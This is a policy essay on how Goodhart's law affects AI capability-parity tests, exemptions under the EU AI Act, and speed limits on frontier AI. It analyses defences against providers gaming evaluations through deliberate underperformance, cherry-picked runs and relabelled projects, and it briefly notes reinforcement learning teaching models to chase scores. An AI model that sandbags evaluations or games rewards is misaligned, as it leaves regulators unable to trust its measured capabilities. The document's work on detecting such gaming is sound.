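*Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people use it to control something. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives the example of colonial Hanoi, where the French authorities paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats so that the rats would breed and supply more tails.

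David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split the law into four mechanisms in 2018, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. Applied to a parity test, they are:

- Regressional: a score is part capability and part error, so a regulator who selects models by score also selects them by error.
- Extremal: the relation between score and capability changes outside the range where people observed it. The Joint Research Centre formula came from 33 models available by early 2025, and it may not hold for much stronger ones.
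- Causal: score and capability usually move together, but a developer changes something that affects only the score. Removing short programming exercises from the training data might lower a model's HumanEval score without making it less useful to a hacker.
- Adversarial: somebody with different aims exploits the measure, for instance by testing a model with poor prompts to win an exemption.

The regressional kind can occur without dishonesty, and a regulator can correct for it. Suppose that among models whose providers apply for an exemption, true ability has a standard deviation of 4 points and test error has a standard deviation of 3. If both follow a bell curve, a model that scores 5 points below the average applicant has a true ability that is, on average, only 3.2 points below it (5 × 4² / (4² + 3²)). That correction fails in the adversarial case, because the size of the error then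 depends on what the provider does.

The damage from gaming depends on how large the errors can get. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how likely very large gaps are. If a provider's best trick lowers a model's score by 3 points, a model that scores 20 points below the reference is still weaker. If some tricks lower scores by 40 points, the models with the lowest scores may be the ones whose providers used the best tricks, not the weakest ones.

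### Effort moves to whatever the rule rewards

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that rewarding a measured task draws effort away from unmeasured ones. In a simple version of their model, a worker spends effort t₁ on a measured task and t₂ on an unmeasured one, and finds both equally tiring. The worker earns w + βt₁, a fixed wage plus a bonus of β for each unit of measured effort. If β is above zero, the worker puts all their effort into the measured task, because only that effort earns a bonus. An employer who needs both tasks done may therefore do best with no bonus. A common example is paying teachers by their pupils' test results, which encourages them to drill for the test rather than teach what it leaves out.

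An exemption rewards a company for low scores on the listed tests, which gives it a reason to neglect finding out what its model can really do. A regulator can respond by making the exemption worth less, or by also measuring how hard the company tried to find out, for example by inspecting its logs.

Limits on AI development can shift effort in the same way. Kaplan responds to Pachocki's proposal on pretraining loss by objecting that a limit on pretraining alone could backfire. According to Faisal, the worry is that companies would pretrain smaller models and then optimise them more heavily. IT之家 adds that this could be dangerous because badly designed rewards in reinforcement learning can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals.

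### When gaming pays

A company that cares only about money will be deterred if:

probability of detection × penalty > gain from gaming

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The infringement has to be intentional or negligent. The gains in this table are invented:

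| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Gain from gaming | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | €5 million | 33% |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €5 million | 8% |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €40 million | 67% |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €600 million | 50% |

Eight percent may be hard to reach because detection takes several steps. Suppose the regulator reruns the tests for one filing in four, the rerun exposes half of the gamed scores, and the regulator can prove negligence or intent in half of those cases. The probability is then 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. The expected fine for the €2 billion company is €3.75 million, so gaming for a €5 million gain would be profitable. The expected fine could be even lower, because the Commission has to keep fines proportionate and might not impose the maximum.

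Rerunning the tests for every filing would quadruple the expected fine to €15 million. The regulator could also make negligence easier to prove. Article 101 covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given in answer to a formal request, but a low score from lazy prompting may be accurate. If the rule specified the minimum prompts, tools and token budget, a company that fell short of them would break it whatever its motive.

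Taking away the gain when a company is caught also helps. If the company keeps the €40 million only when it isn't caught, the condition becomes p × penalty > (1 − p) × gain, and the required detection probability falls from 67% to 40%. That works for an exemption that saves money over many months, but not if the company has already earned the money by releasing its model early.

### A low score as a reason to look closer

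De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that training computation should serve as a screen and not as a definition of risk. A screen is a quick test used to decide which models need a thorough one. Benchmark scores should arguably be used the same way, because an error rate that is tolerable in a screen can be unacceptable in a final decision.

Suppose 100 models exceed the EU's computing threshold and 10 of them are at the frontier. A set of benchmarks flags 9 of those 10, but also 18 of the other 90. If every flagged model faces the full duties, 18 of the 27 face them by mistake. If a flag only leads to a closer examination, the regulator examines 27 models instead of 100 and clears the 18 afterwards. It still misses one frontier model, so it should also examine a few unflagged models at random.

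A rule should treat high and low scores differently. A high score can be enough to put a model in the regulated class unless the provider shows that contamination or tuning inflated it. The provider has the motive and the training data to show this. A low score should lead only to more testing.

Adding other evidence can make gaming harder or easier, depending on how the rule combines it. De Mooy points out that a developer can arrange its training to stay under a computing threshold, or add capability afterwards with methods that use little computation. She would therefore combine the threshold with tests for dangerous capabilities, checks for later changes to the model, incident reports, and data on the model's release and number of users. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of fooling the computing measure and, independently, a 30% chance of fooling the benchmarks. If either measure can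 trigger the duties, the company has to fool both and succeeds 9% of the time. If a low result on either is enough for an exemption, it succeeds 51% of the time.

### The burden of proof and the choice of tester

The AI Act requires the provider to prove that its model doesn't belong in the strict class. The provider knows the model best and can pay for more questions if the result is unclear. If the regulator had to prove that the model does belong there, every weakness in the evidence would help the provider, including weaknesses it had created. The cost is hardest on small companies, though, and a provider may have no way to run a rival's unreleased or withdrawn model as the reference.

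A similar choice comes up in a proposal to limit the computing that companies spend on making AI more capable. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) favors a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects, even if it wrongly counts some harmless work, over one that misses work that speeds up AI. The paper notes that counting all of a company's work would be simple and impossible to evade, but would leave no computing set aside for safety research. A regulator applying a parity rule could likewise avoid gaming completely by treating every model as a frontier model, but the rule would then cover less capable models too.

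Letting the provider run the tests is cheap, but the results are hard to trust. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a mandatory risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He claims that Anthropic has already prepared one document for California's law and kept a separate one for its real policy. Outside auditors may not solve this if the company chooses and pays them. Evaluators who work inside the company would see more, but Mowshowitz says that developers have only partly kept their promises of employee-like access.

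A sensible division of work is for the provider to run the tests and the regulator to rerun them. The AI Act allows the Commission to demand access to models and evaluate them itself or through independent experts. Those powers will deter gaming only if the Commission uses them often enough that providers expect to be checked.

### Published tests and secret ones

The Joint Research Centre proposal and the framework under Executive Order 14409 are nearly opposite. In the proposal, Hobbhahn and colleagues name their benchmarks, publish the formula and suggest giving providers detailed instructions if the authority wants them to assess their own models. An expert group could help revise the tests every six months. The authority would make the final choice of benchmarks, because signs of acceptance such as citation counts are easy to cherry-pick.

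The American framework was due in early August 2026. De Mooy reports that the White House decided to keep it secret, and that the government had worked without published criteria until then. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October and that it was unclear which models it covered. Participation is voluntary, but De Mooy thinks companies have probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

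There are good reasons to keep some of the tests secret. Publishing them risks contamination, and a published list of hacking tests would also show adversaries which attacks the government worries about and perhaps which ones it can't detect. Secrecy also makes it harder for a company that wants a low score to pick out one test to fail. But it does little against a model that underperforms on everything, since doing badly doesn't require knowing the questions in advance.

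The case against secrecy is strongest when the rule itself is secret. A developer then can't tell before training whether its model will need a review, and it can't challenge a decision it doesn't understand. Outsiders can't tell whether officials treat every company alike. De Mooy says that about 100 organisations have early access to models, with no published criteria for choosing them. She also cites reports that the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI has since published results for Chinese models, so any such instruction can't have covered all its work.

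De Mooy's compromise follows older export controls, which published thresholds such as the length of encryption keys while the government's own methods stayed classified. For AI, the government would publish:

- the kinds of capability that trigger a review, and the standard of evidence;
- a maximum length for the review, after which the developer may release the model by default;
- a fixed list of possible outcomes, with written reasons for each decision;
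- a route of appeal to a different authority;
- yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long that took and what it decided.

This is better than either extreme, and the EU could borrow from it in the other direction by keeping its tests as open as Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, except for a set of private questions, which they also allow for. The default release is the most debatable item, because a developer could stall until the time runs out. The time limit should start only when the evaluators have working access.

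### Certainty and a moving target

A company can reasonably object that benchmarks are too unstable to define a legal duty. In 2026 OpenAI stopped recommending two coding benchmarks, one after the other. If the list of required benchmarks changes every six months, a developer planning a long training run may not know which tests will apply when it ends. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend that any policy be flexible enough to replace their method with a better one, which would improve accuracy but add to this uncertainty.

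The usual alternative to a benchmark is a threshold on training compute, which is stable but increasingly inaccurate. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that regulators should consider what a model can do and how much AI speeds up research, as well as the size of a training run. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, he said the rules did not cover the attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face because they relied on a threshold of 10^26 operations. Since June, Anthropic has suggested 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the suggestion more credible. But efficiency gains would eventually make that threshold inaccurate too.

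A regulator can give companies some certainty without freezing the tests. It could judge each filing under the list in force when the company registered its plan, and announce changes some months in advance. The private questions could still change at any time.

The choice of reference model raises the same problem. If the reference stays fixed, a company can plan around it, and small increases can't add up unnoticed. But a fixed reference can't identify "the most advanced" models, because nearly every new model would surpass it within a year or two. The AI Act therefore needs a moving reference, while an exemption based on an older model's safety assessment needs a fixed one. In both cases the result should expire, because better prompts and tools can make an old model more capable after its test.

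The risk of gaming is also a reason to prefer an all-scores rule for exemptions. Suppose the candidate leads the reference by 2 points on each of four tests. If only the average counts, the company can cancel that lead by lowering the candidate's score by 8 points on whichever test is easiest to run badly, and a drop on one test could easily be mistaken for ordinary unevenness across tests. Under an all-scores rule, the company would have to lower the candidate's scores on all four.

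### "Significantly greater capabilities"

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier. Under the speed limit, companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models, and an agency could extend the wait (quoted at length in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

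This is a capability-parity test without a stated measure, margin or reference model. A developer in a hurry would want to show that its new model was only slightly better than the last one. It also wouldn't have to reconcile that claim with its advertising, because the waiting period would begin before many customers had heard of the model.

The rule could use a capability index as its measure. Suppose "significantly greater" means 5 points higher on Epoch AI's index. The rule would have to compare each model with the last one that had completed a waiting period. Otherwise a company could train a series of models, each 4 points above the last, and never have to wait.

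The pace of progress also matters. At 14 points a year, the frontier gains 5 points in a little over four months. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. At 28 points a year, 5 points would take about 65 days, so one 90-day wait would often still be running when the next began. Lawmakers might want a speed limit to have that effect, but they should choose it knowingly. METR's estimate also depended on unreleased models, and the acceleration is much less obvious from public ones. This is another reason for a regulator to see companies' internal scores.

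Time horizons are currently too imprecise to test whether one model is as capable as another. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice its estimate for the previous leader, but the confidence interval was 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Even if the older model's 6 hours were exact, the new model's time horizon could be slightly shorter or eleven times as long.

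Pretraining loss is more precise but measures the wrong thing if most of the gain comes later in training. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges weaknesses in the measure, including that loss doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. Loss also has an unknown floor, set by how unpredictable text really is. Pachocki expects small improvements in loss near that floor to go with larger leaps in intelligence, so a fixed margin would allow bigger and bigger leaps. His proposal also doesn't specify what safety milestone would lift a limit, how anyone would measure it or who would check, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

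Directly measuring how much the new model speeds up AI research would match the rule's purpose most closely. Evaluators could randomly assign research teams the old model or the new one and compare their progress. This would be slow, and the teams given the new model would have to use it, at least on a small scale, for work that the waiting period forbids.

A simpler rule would drop "significantly" and make every new frontier model wait unless the developer proves that the model is no more capable than one that has already waited. Anthropic's voluntary version is closer to this, since it applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the wait lasts only 14 days. Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, calculates that the waits for six generations of models would add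 up to less than three months.

The rule also has to define which work counts as improving future models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic exempts safety and security work and decides for itself what qualifies. Even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't help if the company could use its new model immediately by calling the project safety research. A good default would be to count doubtful cases as capabilities work, as Westover and Sheffield prefer.

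### One decision from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to skip outside evaluation of a new model, B, for cyberattack risk. It claims that B is no more capable than A, an older model that has passed a full assessment. The rule and the numbers that follow are invented:

1. The company registers the exact versions and settings, and reports every run.
2. If B took more than twice as much training computation as A, or leads it by more than 3 points on a capability index, the company must use outside evaluators.
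3. Otherwise, the regulator picks four held-out tests with 850 questions each. On every test, the company must show with 95% confidence that B's lead is below 5 points.
4. The regulator reruns all four tests, applying its own methods equally to both models. B must pass again.
5. Cybersecurity experts work with B for two weeks and can refuse the exemption if they give written reasons.
6. An exemption expires after six months, or earlier if the company changes the model or incident reports contradict the scores.

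B took 1.3 times as much computation as A and leads by 1 index point, so it goes on to the tests. If the models disagree on 20% of the questions, the upper limit on each test is B's lead plus about 2.5 points:

| Test | B's lead, company's runs | Upper limit | B's lead, regulator's runs | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.0 | 3.5 | +0.8 | 3.3 |
| Science | −0.5 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 2.3 |
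| Software | +1.8 | 4.3 | +4.8 | 7.3 |
| Cybersecurity | −2.0 | 0.5 | −1.1 | 1.4 |

B passes in the company's own runs. On the software test, the regulator's better scaffold adds 5 points to B's score and 2 to A's, so B fails and needs outside evaluation. If the regulator had rerun only one test at random, it would have had a three-in-four chance of missing the problem. The rule's least realistic requirement is probably the 850 unseen software tasks. A regulator with fewer tasks would have to accept more refusals of harmless models or a larger margin.

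The refusal could still be a mistake. Going by the software result alone, there is about a 45% chance that B's true lead is above 5 points. Whether to refuse at those odds depends on the costs. Let q be the chance that the model is beyond the margin. Exempting it is the cheaper choice only if:

q × cost of wrongly exempting < (1 − q) × cost of wrongly regulating

Suppose a mistaken exemption causes €50 million of expected harm and an unnecessary evaluation costs €2 million in fees and delay. The expected cost of exempting B would be 0.45 × 50, or about €22 million, and that of refusing would be 0.55 × 2, or about €1 million. At these costs, a regulator should exempt a model only if q is below 3.8%.

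The same costs can be used to decide how much gaming is tolerable. Suppose a regulator receives 100 applications, 80 for models that equal their reference and 20 for models that are 5 points better on one test. With honest testing, about 64 of the equal models and 1 of the stronger ones pass. If the stronger models' providers can run each test ten times and report the results that best help them pass, about 9 of the 20 pass, the same 45% rate as in the earlier GPQA-diamond example. Using more questions doesn't help, because the random variation a company can exploit shrinks at the same rate as the allowance for error.

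| Policy | Wrongly exempted | Wrongly regulated | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt every applicant | 20 | 0 | €1,000 million |
| Test, and nobody games | 1 | 16 | €82 million |
| Test, and the stronger models' providers pick their runs | 9 | 16 | €482 million |
| The same, but reruns catch three-quarters of the gamed passes | 2.25 | 16 | €145 million |
| Exempt nobody | 0 | 80 | €160 million |

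If the regulator catches less than about 72% of the gamed passes, it would do better to abolish the exemption. This calculation ignores equally capable models that fail the rerun by chance, and including them would raise the threshold.

The €50 million and €2 million are guesses, and nobody has good figures for either. Wrongly regulating a model can cost far more than an evaluator's fees if it interrupts service. De Mooy notes that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days in the summer of 2026, which affected customers that had built on them. A mistaken exemption could cause far more than €50 million of harm if the risk is a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. In this example, once the expected harm passes €128 million per mistaken exemption, even honest testing costs more than it saves, so every model should go to outside evaluators.
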